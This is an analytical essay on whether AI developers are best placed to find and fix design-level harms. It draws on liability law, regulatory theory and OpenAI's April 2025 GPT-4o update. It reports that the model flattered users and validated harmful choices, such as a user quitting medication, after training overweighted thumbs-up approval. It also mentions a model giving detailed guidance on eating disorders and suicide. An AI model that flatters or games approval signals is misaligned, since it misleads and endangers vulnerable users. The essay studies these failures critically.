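# Are AI developers best placed to find and fix design-level harms in their own systems?

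## What a design-level harm is, and how one came about

A design-level harm results from choices about an AI system's objective, training, defaults or interface, and occurs while the system works as designed. A chatbot that flatters users because flattery scored well in training can cause one. So can a video feed tuned to hold attention, if it keeps a teenager up until three in the morning. An implementation fault, by contrast, is a mistake in carrying out a design, such as a coding error, and engineers can correct it without changing the design.

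A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model or decides how to train it. Some people argue that developers are best placed to find and repair design-level harms because their staff know the system, can study it from the inside, and can change it. Others argue that people judge their own designs badly, and do so even more when they have money at stake. Both sides can cite an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within five days.

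### Defects, flaws and bugs

In 1998 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, drew a similar distinction when it sorted product defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law casebook chapter, reproduces the text. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", no matter how careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings.

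A Texas lawsuit shows why courts insist on distinguishing manufacturing defects from design defects. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup lurched and hit two parked cars. He said the crash happened because the rear axle had come away from its springs, while Ford said the crash had torn the axle loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had asked the jurors only whether some condition of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous. They could have said yes because of a feature that Ford had deliberately put in every such truck, but that would be a design-defect claim, which requires proof of a safer alternative design.

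*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a design defect affects every unit on the market, while a manufacturing defect affects only the units that were made incorrectly. Under the usual test for a design defect, the injured person has to show that the maker could have used a safer design that was practical and affordable. The legal article *Design Defects* explains that these cases are hard for a more fundamental reason, which is that the maker chose the design it sold, whereas a manufacturing defect is a mistake. Asking a company to find its own design defects therefore means asking it to reconsider a decision it made.

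Software security engineers use the words "bug" and "flaw" for much the same purpose. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input, and so lets an attacker overwrite the computer's memory, has written a bug. Changing a few lines will fix it. A system that trusts each user's own device to report whether that user is an administrator has a flaw. Every line may work as its author intended, yet an attacker can gain administrator access by making their device send a false report. Automated scanners catch many bugs, but finding a flaw usually requires someone to examine the assumptions behind the whole system.

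A harm is design-level if it would still have happened had every part of the system done what its makers meant it to do. The term is broader than the legal idea of a design defect because it does not require that anyone could have foreseen the harm, or that a better design existed at an affordable price.

A harm can involve both an implementation fault and a design choice. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The sensors had detected and tracked the person, but the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and ran Cruise's default pullover routine. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) attribute the failure to the car's logic rather than its perception. The misclassification looks like an implementation fault, but the rule that a car should by default move after a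 crash, when someone may be underneath, is a design choice. Fixing only the misclassification would have left that rule in place.

Misuse and bad deployment are two other sources of harm. Misuse means using a system for a harmful purpose, such as writing fraudulent emails. Bad deployment means using a system for a job or audience it does not suit, as when a clinic lets a general chatbot decide which patients are urgent. Harm from either source can also have a design-level cause, and the difficult cases tend to.

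### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins as a huge set of numbers that aren't yet useful. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody writes rules of grammar or a list of facts for the model, but people do choose its objective. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calls next-token prediction a proxy that humans chose because it leads to systems that can generate language.

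A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into a product. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

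Emmett Shear, a technology executive quoted in the critical review *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, says the two steps carry different risks. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, but the model may copy only their surface features. Reinforcement learning teaches it to pursue a result, which may lead it to find a shortcut to a high score.

The weight given to each reward signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an example with invented numbers, a model can answer a question candidly or flatteringly. The main signal, for quality, gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, for user approval, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two. If approval carries a quarter of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. If approval carries half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The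 switch comes at 37.5 per cent. If approval starts with no weight and two teams each propose shifting a quarter of the total weight to it, each proposal passes a test on its own, but together they train the model to flatter, even though every line of code may be correct.

Developers share these choices with deployers and users. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or service on someone else's model. It chooses the audience and the safeguards, and it often writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users supply the conversation. Hilbert arranges all this in five layers, from the choice of objective through training, deployment and use to oversight after release, and argues that identifiable people make deliberate choices at each.

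One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the models in ChatGPT and runs the service. But when the companion app Replika used an OpenAI model, OpenAI was the developer and Replika the deployer. Under a US Senate bill of September 2025, anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI product counts as a developer, and a developer who operates the product also counts as a deployer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary.

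People who did not build these systems also examine them. An outside auditor studies a developer's systems or practices under an agreement or a legal mandate, often with access that the public lacks. An outside researcher is not commissioned by the developer and usually has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The developer's own staff can have white-box access, which means they can inspect the model's internal numbers and experiment on them.

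### Four hard cases

If a companion chatbot is designed to maximise the time people spend with it and succeeds, a tester who compares it with its specification will find nothing wrong. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, reviewed 27 articles on harmful interfaces. They treat a feature as harmful if it causes harm, whatever its designers intended, and note that intentions are hard to discern. They also describe how such harm can grow. Human-like cues foster trust and attachment, people use the system more, and an adaptive system takes in that use as new data. By this reasoning, the companion chatbot is the clearest case of a design-level harm, because the harm comes from achieving the design objective.

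Replika shows what the harm can look like. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed the companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues answered that adults should be free to do as they wanted. So the staff disagreed about whether to permit the product as well as about how the model behaved. The legal test is also hard to apply here. Lawyers at McGuireWoods ask whether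 a "safer" design of adaptive software may just be a less effective one, and a companion that sends users off to see their friends is less effective by its makers' measure.

Bias that seems to come from a classifier's training data can come from its design. Hilbert's example is an algorithm that ranked US patients for extra care, one of a class of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same access. The designers had trained it to predict past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs, but the two diverge wherever less money is spent on one group's illnesses. The harm came from the choice of what to predict, and could occur even if the cost records were accurate and the code was correct. If an engineer had accidentally loaded the wrong column of data, the patients might have fared just as badly, but that would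 have been an implementation fault, perhaps fixable in an afternoon.

Confident falsehoods are harder to classify, since no developer wants them. Pre-training teaches a model to produce likely text, which may not be true. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper prompted by courts' sanctions on lawyers who relied on AI, argues that if fabrication follows in a calculable way from a model's architecture and its input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than an accident. It also holds the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents. The two claims are compatible, because training can produce the falsehood at the design level even when a lawyer is careless in filing it unchecked. A plaintiff suing the developer would still need to name a practicable design that fabricates less, so fabrication can count as a design-level harm without meeting the legal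 test.

In the last case, someone tricks a model into giving dangerous help. This is misuse, and that person is to blame for the purpose. But if the trick is familiar, the model's failure to resist it also reflects choices about training and safeguards. *AI Product Liability* (2026), a survey of new claims by the law firm K&L Gates, finds that plaintiffs plead missing guardrails as a design defect and foreseeable misuse as a failure to warn. It seems right to count both the misuse and the design as causes. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had guarded against this case more firmly than the other three, since the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for fabrication, but more to track progress than to stop a release. The trouble that came in April did not depend on a malicious user.

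### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The company knew about sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests, and had instructed its models against it in its Model Spec. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began getting puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked several deputies to look into it.

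OpenAI's April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

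The update was arguably a manufacturing defect, because the model departed from OpenAI's written rules and the Texas court looked for departure from specification. But the training ran as OpenAI had set it up, the fault was in the model released to all users, and a lasting fix required changing what training rewarded. The design that matters in a language model is its training objective, data and rewards, regardless of the developer's written rules.

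OpenAI then reviewed the new version. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model at length before release, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

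OpenAI and its employees gave somewhat different accounts of what testers said before launch. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers had worried more about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts may both be accurate if none of this reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, some OpenAI staff had identified the problem before launch.

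OpenAI's leaders weighed good metrics against the unease of a few experts and chose to launch. The company later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI told users that subtle changes had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Altman announced an improvement in "both intelligence and personality".

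Users disagreed almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model said the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports, including one of the model praising a user who described giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. Fortune (2025) describes a flood of examples on social media before OpenAI rolled back the update.

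OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. Based on what it saw, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that earlier version as GG, the update of late March. It had problems too, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. We cannot tell from these cases how many crises the chatbot caused, and they extend well beyond the few days in April. But they suggest that rolling back one bad release did not end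 the harm. In August OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The company also promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and A/B results look good. It committed to adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, letting volunteers try some models early, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune that small interventions might help but a full remedy would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

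### Insiders and outsiders in the same episode

Someone defending developers could cite much of this episode. Some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was off before the company released the update to all its users, while the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Only OpenAI could examine the update's components and trace the flattery to the reward signals, and it had a partial remedy in place within three days of completing the rollout. The company did better five weeks later, when it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. An outsider with black-box access could not have done any of this.

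One argument for outsiders is that users, with only the chat window, took a weekend to spot sycophancy that OpenAI's internal tests had missed. Tests that would have helped were also publicly known. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. Steven Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, concluded that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests", though he also wondered what they would have shown. Neither side can easily cite Adler as support, because he used to work on safety at OpenAI but wrote this after leaving.

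Outsiders did much worse at explaining the failure and checking the repair. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. John Pressman, another commentator in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether they were looking at a small deployment error or an emergency. A defender of developers can take this as proof that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge, but a critic can reply that they lack it because OpenAI did not share it.

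The testers' role is the hardest evidence to assign to either side. The programmer Simon Willison took OpenAI's talk of vibe checks as further evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes", but the vibe check was the only part of this review that gave a correct warning. The testers were employees with long experience of the company's models, as the case for developers would predict. However, they could not delay the release, and OpenAI overruled them based on user approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped to skew the training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* proposes giving testers a veto, so that if they collectively think something is off, the company has to persuade them before it can launch.

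## The claim that developers are best placed, premise by premise

Dealing with a design-level harm involves five tasks: noticing the harm, explaining what in the design causes it, choosing a remedy, carrying it out, and confirming that it worked. A company can be good at some of these and poor at others. Suppose a video feed keeps teenagers awake. A parent or a school nurse may notice before the company does. Explaining the harm means finding out how much of it comes from each of autoplay, late-night notifications, and the metric that engineers trained the feed to raise. Choosing a remedy means deciding how much viewing to give up to improve teenagers' sleep. Engineers then have to change the feed, and someone has to check whether the teenagers sleep longer, which the company's viewing figures may not show.

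After the GPT-4o update, users quickly noticed the flattery, but only OpenAI could change the model. It therefore makes sense to ask who is best placed to find harms and who is best placed to fix them, as well as who is best placed to do both.

### What "best placed" does not mean

A developer is best placed for a task if it would do that task better than a regulator, auditor, outside researcher, deployer or user, even if it would still do it badly.

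Developers can be best placed to find and fix a harm even if others could do it too. Usually only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers, but anyone who uses the model can notice that it flatters people. Being best placed is also different from being morally responsible. A technician who had no part in designing a faulty hospital ventilator may be the best person to get it working again, and a company may owe its customers a remedy for a harm that its own engineers cannot explain.

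The most important confusion in practice is between being able to repair a harm and being entitled to judge it. If a wall cracks in a new house, the builder may know better than anyone what is behind the plaster, but the buyer would be unwise to let the builder decide whether the crack is serious or the repair is sound. A surveyor could judge instead, but would also need to know about the wall and may have to get some of that information from the builder.

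### An exploding bottle and the cheapest cost avoider

The argument for relying on makers is much older than AI. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a waitress sued after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded while she was stocking a restaurant refrigerator and cut deep into her hand. She could not identify a specific careless act by the bottler, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour because the company had controlled the filling and inspection of the bottles, and sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when people handle them carefully.

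Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but wanted a different rule. He argued that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from a defective product even if it had taken every care, because the law should place responsibility wherever that would most reduce the danger. Manufacturers could foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring "as the public cannot", and were "best situated to afford such protection". Consumers no longer had the means or skill to check products themselves, manufacturing processes were often secret, and advertising had taught people to trust trademarks. According to *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno* (2020), lawyers often trace strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to this opinion. California's highest court adopted the rule in 1963.

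Traynor saw the manufacturer's superior knowledge as a reason to make it pay and to stop cases from depending on its account of its own conduct. Under the existing rule, a company could defend itself with evidence that it had been careful. He objected that an injured person could hardly refute such evidence, because she did not know the manufacturing process as the company did.

The evidence in the case also shows that knowledge of a product and control over it can lie with different people. One of the bottling company's drivers had seen other bottles explode but did not know why. An engineer from the firm that made the bottles said it tested about one in 600 by holding it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure was under 50. He called the tests "pretty near" infallible, but the bottling company refilled used bottles without repeating them. AI developers and deployers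 can divide knowledge and control in a similar way.

Traynor's reasoning applies less well to design-level harms. Escola's bottle had a manufacturing defect, either too much gas or flawed glass, and a company that wants to catch such defects knows what to look for. Developers have no figure like 450 pounds per square inch for how agreeable a chatbot should be, and a developer that has chosen the wrong level may keep testing for that level.

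*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by the US legal scholars Calabresi and Hirschoff, later gave the idea a more exact form. Under the usual test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand, a court multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would do and compares the result with the cost of preventing it. If a $500 guard would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 injury, leaving it off was negligent, because the expected cost of the injury was $1,000. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts stop doing this calculation and decide only which party was in the better position to do it and act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would pay for the accident whether or not its decision had been reasonable.

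They used an example to show why the choice of party matters. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If victims receive no compensation for accidents they could have prevented for less than the accident would cost, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution and leave prevention to the victim, because it does not expect to bear the cost of the accident. The victim then spends $50 to prevent it, $45 more than necessary.

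Calabresi and Hirschoff thought that manufacturers would often be the cheapest cost avoiders. They give the example of a product that makes one user in a million lose a leg. A warning does little good, because users cannot tell whether they are the one at risk. The manufacturer can't tell at first either, but it can do research that may lead to a safer product or a test for who is at risk. Similarly, a warning that a chatbot sometimes flatters is of little use to someone already convinced that it has recognised their genius, but the developer can study who is susceptible and what triggers the problem.

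Who is best placed can depend on the facts. If a cosmetic has many substitutes and comes with a reliable test for the danger, the user may be better placed to decide than the manufacturer. If the product is the only drug that can save the user's life, a test and a warning don't help much, and the manufacturer is still the one that can look for a safer drug. Someone who rides a lawnmower along the pavement knows more about the risks and benefits of doing so than its maker does. But a careless user is not always the one best placed to prevent harm. An employer may know that workers sometimes misuse a machine, and be better able than they are to find one that is hard to misuse.

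In a footnote, they add that the party best able to weigh the costs is not always the party best able to act, and that a court must then compare the advantages of each. This split is likely to be common with AI. A deployer that runs a tutoring service may know far more about its pupils than the developer, but have no way to retrain the model.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that researchers who analyse which liability rule for AI would maximise welfare tend to find that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders. Operators can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between their knowledge and the developer's widens. These findings are a good reason to make developers pay for harms, but they don't show who has found and fixed actual harms.

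### Regulators who know less than the firms

Governments have to decide how to regulate companies that understand their own operations better than any inspector does. A food regulator could require every factory to use a certain kind of cooker (a technology-based rule) or limit the bacteria in the finished food (a performance-based rule). It could also require each factory to work out where contamination might enter, decide how to control it, and keep records showing that the controls work (a management-based rule). *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines the use of this last approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

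In a 2001 working paper, the same two scholars described the approach as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. But they concluded in 2003 that it ties the public and private sectors together more closely than other kinds of regulation do, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and because nobody can say exactly what counts as "good management".

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that AI suits this approach especially well. Regulators may be at an "informational disadvantage" to developers, and AI systems vary so much in their design and uses, and change so fast, that fixed rules will often fail to prevent the harms they target. For example, a regulator might ban developers from using race as a variable, and find that their models still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum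 would instead have firms set out what each system is for, identify how it could fail, and test, monitor and correct it. They cite cuts in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under similar requirements in the United States, but warn that good results are never guaranteed.

Coglianese and Crum also want someone to check the firms. Without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions", producing the required plans and taking little notice of them. One of their examples is a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her consistently. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. The company knew far more about its car than any reviewer would have, but it could still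 have used help deciding what to test.

They also distinguish between an AI tool that fails to pursue its maker's goals and one that faithfully pursues bad ones. For a social media company, they would have the regulator ask whether the system's objective is simply to maximise watch time. Knowing the system better helps an honest company discover that training has gone wrong, but it helps much less if the company wants the system to behave as it does.

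### Who makes the claim about AI today

The industry's clearest statement of this claim is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum holds that assessments by outsiders can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. It says outsiders can check whether the company's own assessment was sound, test the model by their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

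Much of the report reads as a good argument for outside assessment. People who repeat a company's tests may find mistakes in how it ran them, or discover that a small change in wording alters the results. Assessors with their own methods can challenge assumptions and find gaps that internal teams might miss. The Forum argues for keeping the developer in charge partly because few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and because the field has no settled standards. It wants developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, and to share with them only the minimum information necessary.

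Hardly anyone proposes abolishing internal teams, so the premise that outsiders cannot replace them is easy to accept. It doesn't follow that the developer should choose when outsiders look and what they see. Assessors are scarce now, but developers could ease the shortage by giving more people access and steady work. The report is also mainly about severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and a company can reason well about those and still fail to notice that its chatbot is making lonely people feel worse.

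Companies disagreed among themselves when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as urging policymakers to "encourage self-assessments by internal teams". OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters including pre-release testing. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, wrote that self-regulation was bound to fail and that even audit-based regimes tended to strengthen the largest companies.

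NTIA itself favoured a mixture of internal and independent evaluation. It accepted that internal assessments help companies identify risks and build their own competence, and give independent evaluators something to examine. It also thought the law might have to require evaluations to make companies answerable for their choices. Here, too, all sides agreed that developers' knowledge was valuable, but they disagreed over whether anyone should be able to compel developers to use it and show their results.

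The widest survey of opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants give ratings anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and overreliance on AI to cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

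Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. One expert said that developers "decide the model design, structure, critical parameters", including default settings. Another compared them to social media platforms, which are the "best point of intervention" against misinformation even though individuals share it. Members of the public affected by AI, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, mostly got a 2 or a 3.

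These ratings can't measure technical knowledge alone. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should act), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm), and asked for a single rating of the whole. An expert could give developers a 5 because they cause the harm, whatever their ability to repair it. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4s and 5s across most of the risks, though nobody supposes that they know the models better than the people who train them. The researchers described disagreement over responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that more data would not settle it, and they did not ask which remedies would work.

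The experts were also clear that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A company that slows down to make its system safer bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes mostly to other people, and its competitors may pull ahead. Competition also tempts companies to press governments for weaker rules. It could therefore weaken both of the groups that the experts held most responsible, when each should be making up for the other's failings.

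### The six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, the case that developers are best placed to find and fix design-level harms rests on six premises:

1. Making an AI system gives its developer knowledge of how it works.
2. Developers can see the harm that their systems do.
3. Developers can recognise faults in their own work.
4. Developers have reason to look for harm, report it and repair it.
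5. Developers alone can change the design.
6. No other arrangement does better.

A false premise need not sink the whole argument. Usually it removes the developer's advantage in some tasks and leaves it standing in others.

Traynor could largely take the knowledge in premise 1 for granted, since a bottling company knows how it fills bottles. If developers lack the equivalent knowledge of AI, they will have the most trouble explaining what causes a harm. They then have to choose a remedy by trial and error, and confirming that it works is harder, because a change may hide the symptom in the cases engineers test without removing the cause. People can still notice a harm without understanding the model, and developers can still make some repairs without knowing the cause, such as going back to an earlier version.

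Premise 2 concerns what happens to people after a system reaches them. A developer might understand every number in its model and not know that a user has stopped sleeping. A developer that can't see such effects can't notice the harm or confirm that a remedy has ended it, since both require looking at the people affected. It will also struggle to choose between remedies without knowing how much damage the present design does. It may still be fully able to explain a harm once someone else has pointed it out.

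Premise 3 needs separate treatment because a company can have all the evidence it needs and still misread it. If an app's records show people talking to a companion chatbot for six hours a day, the team that built it may see a popular product where an outsider would see a problem. If developers tend to misjudge their own work in this way, they will be worse at noticing harms and at checking whether their fixes worked. They may also blame users or a stray bug before they question the design, and then choose a remedy, such as a warning label, that leaves the design unchanged.

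Premise 4 affects every task, because people who are able to do a thing may still not do it. A developer with little to gain may not look for harm. If it finds some, it may choose a cheap remedy over a good one, and it may keep quiet, which prevents anyone else from confirming the repair. Most of the writers who supply the other premises do not assume this one. Traynor wanted liability to discourage manufacturers from selling dangerous products, Calabresi and Hirschoff would make the party best able to prevent an accident pay for it, and Coglianese and Crum want auditors because they expect some firms to cut corners. Only the purely voluntary approach needs premise 4 to be true without any help from the law.

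The word "alone" makes premise 5 stronger than the argument needs. To be best placed to carry out a remedy, a developer only has to be better at it than anyone else. If the premise fails because deployers or users can also change how a system behaves, the developer loses its monopoly on that task, and more remedies are available. If it fails because the developer can no longer alter copies that other people hold, the developer may be unable to fix those copies at all. Even if the premise is wholly true, it supports less than people sometimes infer, because a regulator that cannot rewrite a company's code can still order the company to change its product, and an auditor can still report that the change did not work.

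Premise 6 explicitly compares developers with outsiders, and the argument needs that comparison. Developers might meet every other condition tolerably well and still not be the best choice for some task, or meet several badly and still be the best choice because outsiders would do worse. If the premise is false, it no longer follows that society should leave the whole job to developers, though no particular task becomes impossible.

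People often test premise 6 by comparing a developer working alone with an outsider working alone, which makes it look truer than it may be. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a certain harm and, once it knows, a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the other four tasks. Alone, it will repair the harm about 33 per cent of the time. Outsiders have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the harm but cannot change the model, so alone they never repair it. If both look for the harm independently and the developer does the rest, the chance of a repair rises to 59 per cent, provided the developer acts on what outsiders tell it. If it ignores them, the chance remains 33 per cent.

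## Whether making an AI system gives knowledge of how it works

"Maker's knowledge" is philosophers' term for the understanding that people have of something because they made it. Its best-known defender is Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, who argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)*, he reasoned that to know a thing properly is to know its cause, and that a maker is the cause of what he or she makes. In his view, only God can know nature, because God made it, but people can understand laws and customs because they made them. Premise 1 applies the same reasoning to AI developers.

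When scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome, they wrote into its DNA a sentence they took from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, traces the idea back to antiquity. On this view, people must build a thing to understand it. Premise 1 needs a different claim, that whoever builds a thing will understand it. People baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and Esposito himself calls making a necessary condition for comprehension, "although perhaps not the sufficient" one.

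Vico also described makers who did not know what they were making. In his history of law, legislators passed laws they found useful at the time and unknowingly carried out a larger plan, which he attributed to divine providence. A scholar could discover the plan only by studying the laws afterwards. Training a language model is a little like this, in that engineers choose each step because it improves some score and find out later what the steps have produced together.

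### Sugar in the coffee

Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, uses the example of Alice putting two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. Alice already knows the coffee is sweetened, but Bob has to taste it or ask her. Floridi argues that once Bob has tasted it, he and Alice hold the same information and differ only in how they can account for it. Bob's account rests on observing the coffee, while Alice's rests on having changed it and can include what she was trying to do.

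The example works because Floridi assumes that Alice succeeds. He also prefers systems with simple states that the maker fully controls, such as a chessboard, because they are the easiest cases. A language model is a much harder case. Its developers have a maker's knowledge of how they built it and an observer's knowledge of how it behaves. A developer who says "we added a reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks" needs no test to know this, just as Alice needs no test to know that she added sugar. But nobody at OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o flatter people. The flattery came out of training, and OpenAI had to test the model to discover it, as Bob has to taste the coffee to find out about the sugar.

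*A defence of constructionism* (Floridi, 2011) sets a stricter standard, under which people know something when they can build it and can also fit what they learn into the relations that account for it. A developer can meet the first half by training the same model again. The second half requires an explanation of why that training produced that behaviour, which a developer may lack even after repeating the result many times.

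In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the philosopher of technology Ihde (2008) describes the opposite mistake, the "designer fallacy". This is the belief that designers shape passive material to a purpose and so determine what the finished thing will do. It parallels the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the belief that a text means whatever its author intended. Ihde objects that people find unintended uses, that materials have limits and possibilities of their own, and that the same technology can turn out differently in different cultures.

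Two of these objections fit GPT-4o well. Users used the thumbs-up button in a way OpenAI had not intended, and training produced a way of scoring well that nobody had planned. Designers may still know their designs thoroughly, but their intentions are weak evidence of what the system does.

### What developers know, and what they have to test

Developers know a great deal that outsiders don't, including where they got the training data, how they filtered it, which reward signals they used, how heavily they weighted each, which versions they discarded, and which experiments failed. This knowledge is most useful for explaining a harm, as when OpenAI looked for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery.

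Suppose an update combines four changes and the new model flatters people. Each change can be included or left out, so there are 16 combinations. A developer could train a version for each and find out whether one change causes the flattery or whether two cause it only together. Sixteen full training runs might cost too much, but the developer may already have some of the versions from earlier experiments and can use smaller models for others. An outsider who can only chat with the finished product can't make any of these comparisons.

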